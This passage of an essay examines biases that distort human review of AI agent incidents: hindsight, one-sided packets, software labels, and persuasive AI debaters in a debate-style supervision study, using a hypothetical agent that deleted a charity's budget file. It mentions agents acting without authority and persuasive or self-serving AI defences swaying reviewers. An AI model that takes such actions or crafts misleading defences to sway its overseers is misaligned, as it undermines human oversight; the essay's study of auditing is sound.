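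According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of participants who did not know about the flood said the city should hire an operator. Among participants who knew about it, 56.9% said the city should have hired one, and this group also gave higher estimates of the probability of a flood. Most of the first group would therefore not have hired an operator, a decision that most of the second group considered negligent.

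People can also excuse misconduct when it turns out well. Kamin and Rachlinski describe an experiment in which Casper and colleagues asked students and people called for jury service about a lawsuit over an allegedly illegal police search. Participants were less sympathetic to the plaintiff if the search had uncovered damning evidence against him, although what the police find has no bearing on whether a search was legal. A panel could likewise be too lenient with an agent that saves the organisation money by ignoring a restriction.

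Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that professional judges also show hindsight bias. In many legal systems, criminal negligence requires that the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and the court must decide this after the harm has occurred. There is some evidence, however, that judges are less susceptible than juries.

### Harsher judgements and false convictions

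Harsher judgements are not necessarily less accurate. Aiyer, van Sassen, Lea and their colleagues mainly measured how harsh judgements were, for example by how bad a decision seemed or how much blame someone deserved. The trainees in van Sassen's cases had overlooked a plausible diagnosis, so the supervisors who failed them may have judged them more accurately than those who passed them.

Caplan's and Kamin's experiments measured judgments closer to an audit finding, but neither experiment had an independent correct answer to check them against. So when reviewers reached opposite verdicts on identical conduct, we can't tell whether knowing about a bad outcome led them to find fault where there was none or helped them notice real failings.

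*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring error rates. The researchers gave 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians, four cases from an earlier American study, chosen so that the care ranged from excellent to poor. Each doctor read each case with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. For three of the cases, the table shows the share of doctors who did not consider the care adequate.

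| Case and intended quality of care | Good outcome | No outcome stated | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 12% | 16% | 56% |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 57% | 69% | 91% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 76% | 92% | 95% |

If we treat the abdominal pain case as clean and the chest pain case as a violation, learning of a bad outcome raised the false-positive rate from 16% to 56%, but the true-positive rate only from 92% to 95%. In the bell-curve model, d′ falls from 2.4 to 1.5, so the bad outcome did more than lower the doctors' threshold. It made acceptable care look much worse but had little effect on how they judged the poor care, which already looked bad. If we use the trauma case as the violation instead, d′ falls only from 1.5 to 1.2.

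Good outcomes caused the opposite error, making doctors too lenient. In the chest pain case, 8% of doctors considered the poor care adequate when no outcome was stated, compared with 24% when they read that the patient had done well.

These estimates are rough because there was only one case at each level of quality, about 60 doctors saw each ending, and the quality labels were themselves expert opinions. The outcome also made no significant difference in the fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors all recognised how rare its bad outcome was. Outcomes may therefore be most misleading when conduct is acceptable but open to criticism, as the charity's deletion was.

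None of these experiments involved an AI agent. Reviewers might sympathise less with software than with a colleague, or judge it more dispassionately. Most of the case files were also much shorter than an audit packet. Lea and colleagues gave participants the findings of an investigation, and found that the outcome had a fairly small effect on responsibility ratings. The outcome might matter less when reviewers have more evidence, but their experiment can't confirm this because they didn't vary how much evidence participants received.

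### When the outcome is evidence

Fischhoff himself raised the objection to this research that people who change their minds after learning the outcome may be reasoning correctly. A judge who knows of four almost identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, should raise his estimate of their chances after hearing that they have won a fifth. People do seem to learn from outcomes. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments by Groß and colleagues in which hindsight bias went together with better estimates in new cases.

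Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows when an outcome should affect a finding:

odds of a violation after learning the outcome = odds before × (chance of the outcome if there was a violation / chance of the outcome if there was none)

Both chances must take into account everything else the reviewer knows. If the fraction is 1, the outcome is irrelevant. If it is above 1, the outcome is evidence of a violation, and ignoring it discards information.

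Suppose an agent deletes 10,000 files and in 200 cases breaks a rule by not asking permission first. The deletion causes serious harm in 30% of those cases but in only 5% of the other 9,800, because someone who is asked about an important file will usually say no. That makes 60 harmful deletions with a violation and 490 without one. Learning that a deletion caused serious harm should therefore raise the estimated chance of a violation from 2% to 11%.

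That increase is large, but there is still an 89% chance that the agent did nothing wrong. A reviewer who convicted on the harm alone would be wrong in about eight cases out of nine.

A panel can also easily count the harm twice. If the organisation sends it only harmful deletions, every packet contains a bad outcome, so the outcome can't help the panel tell one packet from another. The base rate of violations among these packets is already 11%, and a reviewer who multiplies the odds by six again for the harm will put the chance of a violation at 42%. This is a realistic danger because outcomes influence which cases people investigate. Participants in Lea's experiment rated the importance of investigating at 4.09 out of 5 after little or no harm and 4.73 after a death.

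Reviewers learn nothing about the quality of a decision from its outcome if they already know everything the decision-maker knew. In the bypass experiment, participants knew that 8% of patients died from the operation. If the physician had no other relevant information, the patient's death was equally likely whether or not the physician had thought carefully, so it shouldn't have changed anyone's opinion of the decision. Some participants may have assumed that the physician had missed a warning sign, but the case description didn't include one.

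Fischhoff's second experiment is harder to explain as sensible updating. He told students the outcome and asked what they would have thought without knowing it. The outcome may have taught them something about colonial wars, but that could not change what they would have said before learning it. They still raised their estimates almost as much as students who were not given this instruction. An audit panel faces the same problem when it asks what an agent should have foreseen from the information the agent had.

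A reviewer who wants to rely on an outcome should therefore be able to explain why it would have been less likely without a violation. For example, the reviewer might say that the manager would probably have refused if the agent had asked her about a budget file, and the rest of the panel can then consider whether that is true. Saying only that the charity lost its grant does not explain how the violation made the loss more likely.

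### Warnings, alternative outcomes and hidden endings

Warning reviewers about hindsight bias is the simplest remedy, but it has a poor record. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier experiments in which researchers alerted people to the bias, urged them to try harder or rewarded unbiased answers, all without success. Asking people to consider how else events could have turned out reduced the bias in some experiments but did not eliminate it.

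Kamin and Rachlinski combined these methods in a third version of the Duluth recording, in which the judge told participants to recognise the influence of hindsight and to consider alternative outcomes, as the city had done. Their verdicts and probability estimates did not differ significantly from those of people who had heard no such instruction. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

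A warning did reduce the bias among the novices in Weber's experiment, though that experiment was also small. In van Sassen's experiment, the supervisors marked each trainee again after writing their feedback, and this extra reflection did not significantly change the scores. Imagining that the charity had kept a backup is one way to consider alternative outcomes. It's worth doing because it takes only a minute, but a panel shouldn't assume that it has removed the bias.

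These remedies may fail because people do not know what they need to correct. Fischhoff suggested that people immediately fit the outcome into everything else they know about the case, which would explain why knowing the outcome changed how relevant individual facts seemed. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) similarly attributes the bias to people not realising how much an event has changed their view of the world. A reviewer can easily set aside the sentence "the charity missed its deadline", but will find it much harder to stop seeing the budget file as important.

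Some legal scholars would require stronger evidence of negligence, to compensate for courts that are too ready to find it. This could correct a threshold that has become too low, but it would not restore a lost ability to tell good care from poor care. In Plaum's cases, doctors who had read the bad outcomes were worse at telling the two apart, and a stricter standard would have made them miss more of the poor care.

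The strongest evidence for hiding outcomes from reviewers comes from experiments that compare reviewers who know the outcome with reviewers who don't. In Plaum's abdominal pain case, 16% of doctors who read no outcome judged the care inadequate, compared with 56% of those who read about a bad outcome. Lawyers have considered a similar approach for courts, in which one jury would decide whether the defendant was negligent without hearing about the harm. Kamin and Rachlinski say that this may be the only way to eliminate the bias completely, but that it would be hard in practice. Jurors would probably realise that an accident had happened because otherwise there would be no trial.

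An audit panel can avoid that problem by also reviewing cases that ended well, so that receiving a packet no longer implies that something went wrong. Plaum and colleagues recommend reviewing care whatever its outcome because bad care would otherwise escape attention when it does no harm. However, reviewing more cases costs more, and the lower base rate of bad care among them makes each adverse finding less reliable.

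For the charity, someone outside the panel could remove the missed deadline from the packet. Each reviewer would then record a finding, their confidence in it and the reasons for both. The panel would learn the outcome only after that. Reviewers could still change their findings, but they would have to say what they had learned from the outcome about the agent's conduct. The panel could then still use the outcome as evidence, and there would be a record of how much it changed the result.

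Some early evidence suggests that people can keep views they formed before learning the outcome. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, held group discussions with doctors in England and Wales about a psychiatric case. Halfway through, the researchers revealed that the case had ended in a suicide, a homicide or no incident. The doctors kept the treatment plans they had favoured, but they reinterpreted the case. After learning of a homicide, for example, they emphasised signs of danger to others that they had given less attention before. The results were preliminary, with ten participants and no comparison group that knew the outcome from the start.

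Hiding the outcome isn't always possible. The panel can judge whether the agent should have deleted budget_v3 without knowing about the deadline, but not without knowing about the deletion. Later records can also mix the outcome with evidence. If the manager had written to a colleague that evening, "We've missed the deadline, and I think I tapped yes to something on my phone", removing the message would have protected the reviewers from hindsight but hidden the best evidence that the agent had asked. The person preparing the packet should instead black out only the first half of the sentence.

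## Experiments on selective presentation and irrelevant context

The person preparing a packet decides more than whether to black out the outcome, and can mislead a panel without including a false statement. They might leave out one side's evidence, add incriminating but irrelevant facts, show the reviewers somebody else's verdict first, or change how the same event looks. The charity's packet contained an incident report from people who had just lost a grant, but no account from anyone speaking for the agent.

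### Hearing only one side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people allow for arguments they know they haven't heard. In one experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors arguing two civil lawsuits. In one of these, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest because its manager had called the police when the representative insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor. Some students heard only the plaintiff's lawyer, some only the defendant's, and some both. They then predicted how many of 20 jurors who had heard both lawyers sided with the plaintiff.

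Students who heard only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes on average, compared with 7.7 for those who heard only the defendant's lawyer and 9.9 for those who heard both. The students in the one-sided groups knew that the jurors had heard more than they had, but did not adjust their predictions enough. In a written version of the experiment, the lawyers' arguments added no facts to a background summary that everyone read, so students could have worked out much of the other side's case. The two one-sided groups' predictions still differed by about three votes.

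Hearing one side also made people more confident. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. In the video experiment, the ranges averaged 7.9 votes among students who heard one lawyer and 8.6 among those who heard both, although the first group's predictions were no more accurate. One side's story is usually consistent with itself, and Brenner and colleagues suggest that people's confidence depends on that consistency.

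The bias was largest in the written cases where both sides had persuasive arguments and the jurors split almost evenly, and small where the jurors nearly all agreed. There were only six cases, so this pattern could be due to chance. If it is real, it would be a problem for audit panels, because organisations mostly need them for cases that aren't obvious.

The students predicted votes rather than deciding the cases, so the experiment gives no error rates. It may also understate the danger of a one-sided packet, because the students could guess what the drugstore's lawyer would say. No reviewer could have guessed from the charity's packet that the manager had tapped "yes" on her phone.

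### Irrelevant context and the side that pays

The psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues ran the best-known experiments on irrelevant context. They gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the examiners had already judged in casework, along with a story that suggested the opposite answer. In one experiment, they told the examiners that the prints were the ones the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Some examiners reversed their earlier decisions, but only a handful took part in each experiment.

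In Ulery's retest, examiners often changed difficult identifications without hearing any story, so a changed answer doesn't prove that a story caused the change. An experiment on context therefore needs control prints presented without a story. The effect of context is the difference between the rates of change with and without the story. Even a small effect could matter, because in Thompson's model a slightly lower threshold greatly reduces the value of an identification.

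Who employs reviewers is another piece of context that should not affect their judgement. It is hard to tell from real trials whether it does because lawyers choose experts who they think will support their side, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. To avoid this problem, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, but falsely told some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

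Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which a retired lawyer spent only 15 minutes with the experts, posing as a prosecutor to half of them and as a defence lawyer to the rest. The experts then scored the files with two standard tools, including the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which a score of 30 or more is usually considered dangerous. In each of the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's.

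The researchers also paired prosecution experts with defence experts, as in a trial. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher than the defence's expert did. Boccaccini says normal variation would produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3% of pairs.

The effect was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which is more structured. Palo Alto University suggests that the checklist is more vulnerable because it relies more on clinical judgement. This matches Brenner's finding that one-sided arguments had the most influence in evenly balanced cases. This kind of bias probably affects an audit panel most on questions such as whether a file was "still in use", and least on whether a server recorded a deletion.

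Neither experience nor specialty predicted which experts gave slanted scores. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to bias, experts usually named people unlike themselves. Those in the public sector named private practitioners, for example, and older experts named younger ones. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic evaluators see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, and that they name willpower and introspection as remedies. Organisations therefore can't rely on reviewers to report their own bias.

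Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse. Participants were told they had been hired by the defence, the victim's lawyers or the court. This made no significant difference to how credible they found the allegation, but those assigned to the defence gave more weight to evidence against it.

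The plan called for at least 206 participants, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect on the ratings. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments on credibility assessments. Letters from the prosecution or the defence biased participants in the experiments by Sauerland and colleagues, but similar letters did not in those by Arbiyah and colleagues.

None of these experiments had a correct answer to compare with the experts' opinions. Murrie's result shows that at least some experts gave wrong scores, since the same offender can't deserve two different scores. It doesn't show which side's experts were less accurate.

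### Seeing another verdict first

In an AI audit, software often scans an agent's records and labels what it finds, and a person then checks the labels. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, did this with AI agents that solved arithmetic problems using a calculator. They had rigged the calculator to give a wrong result 15% of the time. Their software labelled whether each agent's final answer was correct, whether the agent had recovered from a wrong result, whether that result had mattered, and whether the agent had checked it.

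One of the researchers reviewed 90 of the 180 records with the software's labels visible. For 67 of these, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering the four questions separately. Two other people then labelled a random sample of 40 records without seeing any labels. The table shows how often each person agreed with the software, leaving out records where the comparison didn't apply.

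| Label | Reviewer who saw the labels | Blind annotator 1 | Blind annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Agent recovered from the wrong result | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Wrong result mattered to the answer | 18 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Agent checked the result | 67 of 81 | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

Letting reviewers confirm the software's label with one click inflates agreement, because disagreeing takes more work. A reviewer who knows the suggested answer may also look for reasons to accept it. In the extreme case, a reviewer who confirms every label without reading anything will always agree with the software, however bad the labels are.

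Suppose the labels are right 80% of the time, and a reviewer who works independently is right 90% of the time. The reviewer would agree with 74% of the labels. If the reviewer instead accepts three quarters of the labels unread and judges the rest independently, agreement rises to over 93%, although the labels are no more accurate.

Adeniji and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure favoured agreement and that all 67 agreements about final answers came from one-step confirmations. They also improved the software after the first review, then tested it on the same records. Before that change, the reviewer agreed with only 14 of the 18 labels about whether a wrong result mattered.

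The table can't show how much of the difference came from seeing the labels, since the first reviewer picked records partly because the software had flagged them, while the blind annotators had a random sample. The labels for final answers were probably right, because both blind annotators agreed with all of them.

The blind annotators found it much harder to judge whether the agent had checked a result. They agreed with each other on only 30 of the 40 records, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An ambiguous rule may be part of the problem, because the software treated any repeated calculation as a check, even when an agent was stuck in a loop. If reviewers can't agree on what counts as a check, showing them a label will produce agreement without settling what counts as one.

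### The same event in slow motion

In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) ran four experiments in which 1,610 people watched either surveillance footage of a real murder or violent contact in professional football. Both versions of each video contained the same frames, but people who saw the action in slow motion judged it more intentional than those who saw it at normal speed, partly because they felt the person had more time to act.

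Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* reports that the effect of slow motion persisted even when viewers knew how much time had actually passed. Bownds (2016), in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*, quotes the paper's summary of four further experiments with 2,737 people, in which watching at both speeds reduced the bias without eliminating it. According to Medical Xpress (2016), people who watched both versions were still just under twice as likely to vote for a first-degree murder conviction as those who watched only at normal speed.

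These results apply directly in court. WTTW News' *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds* describes a murder case in which prosecutors argued that the jurors couldn't be biased because they had seen the video both in slow motion and at regular speed. Vision researchers at the University of Lincoln recommend keeping slow-motion viewing as short as possible and avoiding repeats, because their experiments suggest that viewers quickly get used to the slower speed.

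Slow motion can also reveal details that are invisible at normal speed, and the researchers had no independent record of what the people in the videos intended. But a false impression of how long someone had to think is an error regardless of what that person intended.

If an AI agent reads a folder, chooses a file and deletes it within two seconds, a log that gives each step its own page might similarly make the steps look like considered decisions. This is only an analogy, since Caruso's participants watched people, not software. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much an AI agent has considered, because an agent can process a long document in seconds. A packet could show the steps on a timeline drawn to scale, next to the agent's recorded reasoning for each.

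### Persuasive arguments from AI debaters

Presentation can also sway people who hear both sides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied a proposal for supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The proposal depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood.

The researchers generated debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's later speeches in one of four ways: making them longer, adding jargon, relying on a logical fallacy or building the argument around facts from that side's opening speech. The facts of the story stayed the same. Each of 369 people recruited online judged one of 68 debates.

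The rewriting shifted judgements towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect.

The human judges identified the culprit about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The most confident judges were right less than half the time. People also had trouble noticing the manipulation. About 55% reported biased arguments in the rewritten debates, compared with 49% in the unaltered debates.

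Most judges sided with the rewritten argument, whether their main reason was physical evidence (69%), a suspect's opportunity to commit the crime (67%) or a suspect's behaviour (62%). Only two of the eight judges who pointed to an inconsistency sided with it, but eight people are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies helps.

Judges who relied on physical evidence seemed more accurate. They were right in 77% of instances (43 of 56), compared with 46% (86 of 186) for everyone else who explained their decision. The difference is much less impressive when the figures are broken down by story.

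| Story | Relied mainly on physical evidence | Gave another main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 12 of 19 right (63%) | 31 of 41 right (76%) |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 29 of 34 right (85%) | 4 of 16 right (25%) |
| The other two stories | 2 of 3 right (67%) | 51 of 129 right (40%) |

Nearly all the people who cited physical evidence were judging the two easier stories, and in one of those they did worse than people who didn't cite it. The advantage of citing physical evidence came almost entirely from *The Diamond Necklace*, where heel marks in the carpet pointed to the culprit and a colonel's large pockets made an innocent man look suspicious. People who noticed the right clue got the right answer, but this doesn't show that physical evidence is generally more reliable. An audit panel told to trust its server logs over everything else would still have convicted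 the charity's agent.

### Removing irrelevant context

The simplest remedy for irrelevant context is to remove it before reviewers see the packet. ASU Now's *Implicit bias* (2016) describes how the psychologists Tess Neal and Stanley Brodsky took 25 methods that forensic experts use to control their own bias and sorted them by whether research supports them. A promising alternative, according to Neal, is blinding, in which the expert doesn't know which side will use the findings. An audit panel could similarly work without knowing whether the agent's developer or an angry customer commissioned the review.

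It can be difficult to decide what is irrelevant. Suppose the charity's files include an email complaining that "the useless logging service crashed again at two". The word "useless" could prejudice reviewers against the system, but the email also explains the gap in the agent's log. If someone removed the whole email, reviewers might suspect that the agent had deleted its own records.

The bell-curve model gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by withholding context. Suppose the core records separate violations from clean cases with a d′ of 2, and additional context would do so with a d′ of 1 if used alone. If the errors in the two are independent, a reviewer who combined them perfectly would have a d′ of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. At a false-positive rate of 10%, that reviewer would catch 83% of violations with the context and 76% without it. The loss could be worth accepting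 if reviewers would otherwise give the context far too much weight.

Whoever removes material from the file has to read all of it first, and that person can be biased too. If they remove a message that helps the agent, the panel will receive a one-sided packet. A list of every removal, with reasons, would let someone outside the panel check for this.

### Revealing evidence in a fixed order

A panel can still use context that might bias its judgment by looking at it later. Forensic scientists call this sequential unmasking. For example, a fingerprint examiner records the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, so that the suspect's print can't influence which features the examiner notices.

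For the charity, reviewers would first read the manager's instruction, the server's log and the agent's log, and write down what they could and could not establish from them. They would then read the incident report and any earlier verdict, including labels assigned by software. As with a hidden outcome, they could change their findings at each stage if they explained why.

The procedure takes longer, and reviewers may become attached to their first answer. Van Sassen's supervisors hardly changed their marks when asked to reconsider them. If a fixed order puts the decisive evidence late, reviewers could therefore keep an early mistake. Some records also make no sense in isolation. A reviewer can't judge whether a deletion broke an instruction without reading the instruction, so the order has to follow the questions the panel needs to answer.

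The order in which people hear or read the two sides may also affect their judgments. In Liu's debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, with two stories in each order, so the difference may partly reflect which stories were easier. Brenner and colleagues varied the order within each case and found no reliable effect, though only 34 people in that experiment read both sides. Where reviewers must read competing accounts, an organisation can give half of them the accusation first and the other half the defence first, so that any effect of order doesn't push the whole panel in the same direction.

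### Giving the accused side its own account

Brenner's results support letting somebody speak for the agent. Students who heard both lawyers made predictions between those of the two one-sided groups and were less overconfident. But a weak defence can leave the agent worse off than no defence. *When negative evidence increases confidence* (2002) reports four experiments in which people who heard a weak case for one side of a dispute often became more confident in the other side. This was more likely when the case they had heard first was strong.

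Medical Xpress (2011) describes a related result by Fernbach, Sloman and Darlow, who found that people given weak evidence for a prediction can think the prediction less likely than people given no evidence. They may treat the weak reason as the best available and stop thinking of others. If the agent's only defence were that the file was in a folder of drafts, the charity's panel might forget that the missing log could contain a better defence.

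A strong defence may persuade reviewers without being true. In Liu's experiment, the rewritten arguments influenced judges both when the arguments accused the culprit and when they accused an innocent person. A company with a capable AI model could produce a long, technical defence for every incident at almost no cost. The agent's own explanation after the event may be no more reliable. Either account should therefore cite specific records that reviewers can check, and someone who doesn't benefit from the verdict should be able to search for other records.

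Brenner and colleagues tested a much simpler alternative. They asked some students to rate whether the missing side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read before predicting the jury's vote. The predictions of the two one-sided groups differed by 2.7 votes out of 20 when students answered this question first, compared with 7.1 when they were not asked it. On average, students rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker, which suggests that those who were not asked had failed to think about the missing side at all, rather than considering it and finding it weak.

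More elaborate exercises have been less effective at reducing bias toward an employer. Otzipka and Volbert asked half their participants to compare each piece of evidence with several competing explanations in a table, but this did not significantly change their ratings or the evidence they chose. Sauerland either told participants to consider both sides or gave them three alternative scenarios to weigh, and neither reduced the bias. Brenner's question may have worked because his students had no employer to please and had simply overlooked something.

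The charity's engineer was in much the same position, since she had no stake in the verdict and had not considered what the missing seven minutes might contain. It takes about a minute to ask each reviewer what evidence would best support the agent and which record would contain it. Here, the answer would have been the agent's log from 14:02 to 14:09.

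## Real cases reviewed twice, and accuracy estimated without an answer key

The charity could discover its panel's mistake only if someone found the manager's "yes" on her phone. In most real cases no such evidence turns up, so nobody can calculate error rates directly. Researchers instead give the same case to two or more reviewers and measure how often they agree. They can use that agreement to estimate accuracy, but only with some extra assumptions, because reviewers can agree and still be wrong.

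### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 packets separately.

| | Reviewer B: adverse finding | Reviewer B: no adverse finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: adverse finding | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Reviewer A: no adverse finding | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 90 packets, but each makes an adverse finding in only 6% of packets, so they would agree on most packets even if they chose those 6% at random. The chance that both would make an adverse finding is 0.06 × 0.06, and the chance that neither would is 0.94 × 0.94, so they would be expected to agree on 88.72% of packets.

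Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance the agreement is, as a share of the most it could be. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or 0.11. If both reviewers had convicted in half of the packets and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.80.

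Kappa depends on how common violations are as well as on how accurate the reviewers are, so a low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewers are poor. If two reviewers each catch 80% of violations and flag 10% of clean cases, and their errors are independent, their kappa is 0.49 when half of the cases contain violations but 0.10 when 2% do. Comparing kappas from audits with different base rates is therefore misleading.

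Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected by rare categories. For the table above, it is 0.89. Because the same votes can produce both 0.11 and 0.89, publishing the table itself is safer. The table shows that at least one reviewer made an adverse finding in 11 packets, and that both did in only one of them.

Reviewers must also work without seeing each other's verdicts, because seeing them inflates agreement. Some disagreement is unavoidable even then, since the same person sometimes judges the same case differently. On a retest, fingerprint examiners changed about one in ten of their earlier correct conclusions.

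### Doctors reviewing deaths

Medicine has the longest record of experts judging real cases twice. In a 2001 study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, doctors read the records of 111 patients who had died in seven American veterans' hospitals. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the doctors judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were "probably or definitely preventable". The doctors did not all agree.

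That disagreement affects the total as well as the individual verdicts. The panel in the first section, for example, made 114 adverse findings when there were only 20 violations, so counting its findings would overstate the number of violations almost sixfold. Hayward and Hofer adjusted for the variation between reviewers and considered how long each patient would otherwise have lived. They estimated that with optimal care only 0.5% of the patients would have lived for another three months or more in good cognitive health.

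The result mattered because the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, had estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 hospital patients a year. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* points out that the studies behind that estimate had not formally assessed how reliable their judgements of preventability were.

One of the earlier researchers defended those studies in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2001). He suspected that many of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things were not as bad as people said. He also noted that their 6% was close to the 8% in his own study. The first objection is reasonable, since nobody knew the right answers. The second is weaker, because two groups can find the same number of preventable deaths without agreeing on which deaths they were. In the table above, for example,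 both reviewers convicted in 6% of packets.

Later studies have found similar disagreement. Researchers often measure reliability with an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between cases rather than between reviewers. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* gives a reliability of 0.27 for the British reviews and 0.22 or 0.23 for the American ones, depending on the rating scale. Almost all earlier studies of this kind had found values of about 0.2 to 0.3.

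If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* reviewers' ratings has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.25, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.50, and reaching 0.80 would take twelve. In *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) criticised a British government plan to rank hospitals using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. One of their two objections was that it is difficult to tell whether a particular death was avoidable.

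### Agreement after discussion

Panels often try to resolve disagreements by talking. Hofer and colleagues tested this in 2000 with 13 physicians, who made 741 reviews of 95 hospital records. Each patient had suffered a severe adverse event linked to an abnormal laboratory result, such as kidney failure or a dangerously low potassium level. Each physician first rated alone how good the medical care had been and how far it had caused the event. The physicians then discussed the case in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated it again.

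| Reliability of ratings | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the event, within a pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Cause of the event, between pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care, within a pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care, between pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion made partners agree much more with each other but hardly more with anyone else. If discussion had brought every pair closer to the truth, different pairs should also have moved closer to each other. Before discussing a case, partners already agreed more than strangers did, which suggests that people who work together develop shared habits. An audit panel's unanimity after a meeting is therefore weak evidence that another panel would have reached the same finding. An organisation has to give the packet to a second panel to test that.

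In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent about 10% of submitted papers to two independent committees, each with its own reviewers and discussions. The committees disagreed on whether to accept a paper in 23% of cases.

The two committees agreed on about 77% of the papers, but they agreed much less on which ones to accept. Each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. About 11.5% of all papers were ones that the first committee accepted and the second rejected, so about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have failed with the other. Kappa was about 0.35. Adverse findings, like acceptances, are usually the rarer verdict, so the equivalent measure for an audit is the share of one panel's adverse findings that a second panel would also make.

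Individual peer reviewers can agree even less. At one general medical journal, reviewers' agreement on whether to recommend rejection had a kappa of 0.11. The editors still relied on these recommendations, rejecting 88% of papers that every reviewer recommended rejecting and 20% of those that no reviewer did.

Some of this disagreement may not be error, since there may be no correct answer to whether a paper deserves a place. Audit panels have the same problem when a rule is ambiguous.

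### Annotators who disagreed about a policy

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied AI agents that handled simulated requests from airline and retail customers. Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 conversations. They saw the company's policy, the full conversation and the agent's changes to the database, but no verdicts from software.

| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
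|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Was it right to change the data, or to leave it alone? | 75.0% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Did the agent comply with the policy? (first round) | 65.0% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Did the agent comply with the policy? (second round) | 74.2% | 0.31 | 0.60 |

The two annotators agreed least on policy compliance, although both were reading the same policy. After the first round they met and settled one point of interpretation, agreeing that an agent complied if the final state complied, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. For example, an agent might cancel a booking without authority and then restore it. A reviewer could reasonably call that a violation or say that no violation remains, but under the new criterion the agent complied. The annotators then labelled policy compliance again, separately.

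Raw agreement rose by nine percentage points, but kappa fell slightly because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement from 49% to 63%. We can work out from the published coefficients that in the first round, both annotators found a violation in at least 30 conversations, and only one annotator found a violation in another 42. In the second round, these counts fell to 13 and 31. The meeting therefore reduced the number of disputes, but it reduced agreed violations even more.

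The evidence did not change between the two rounds. The new criterion is sensible, but an organisation that wants to know about every unauthorised action, including those an agent later reversed, would need the opposite one. The annotators settled their remaining disagreements in another meeting and recorded 37 violations, a count that is correct only if one accepts their criterion.

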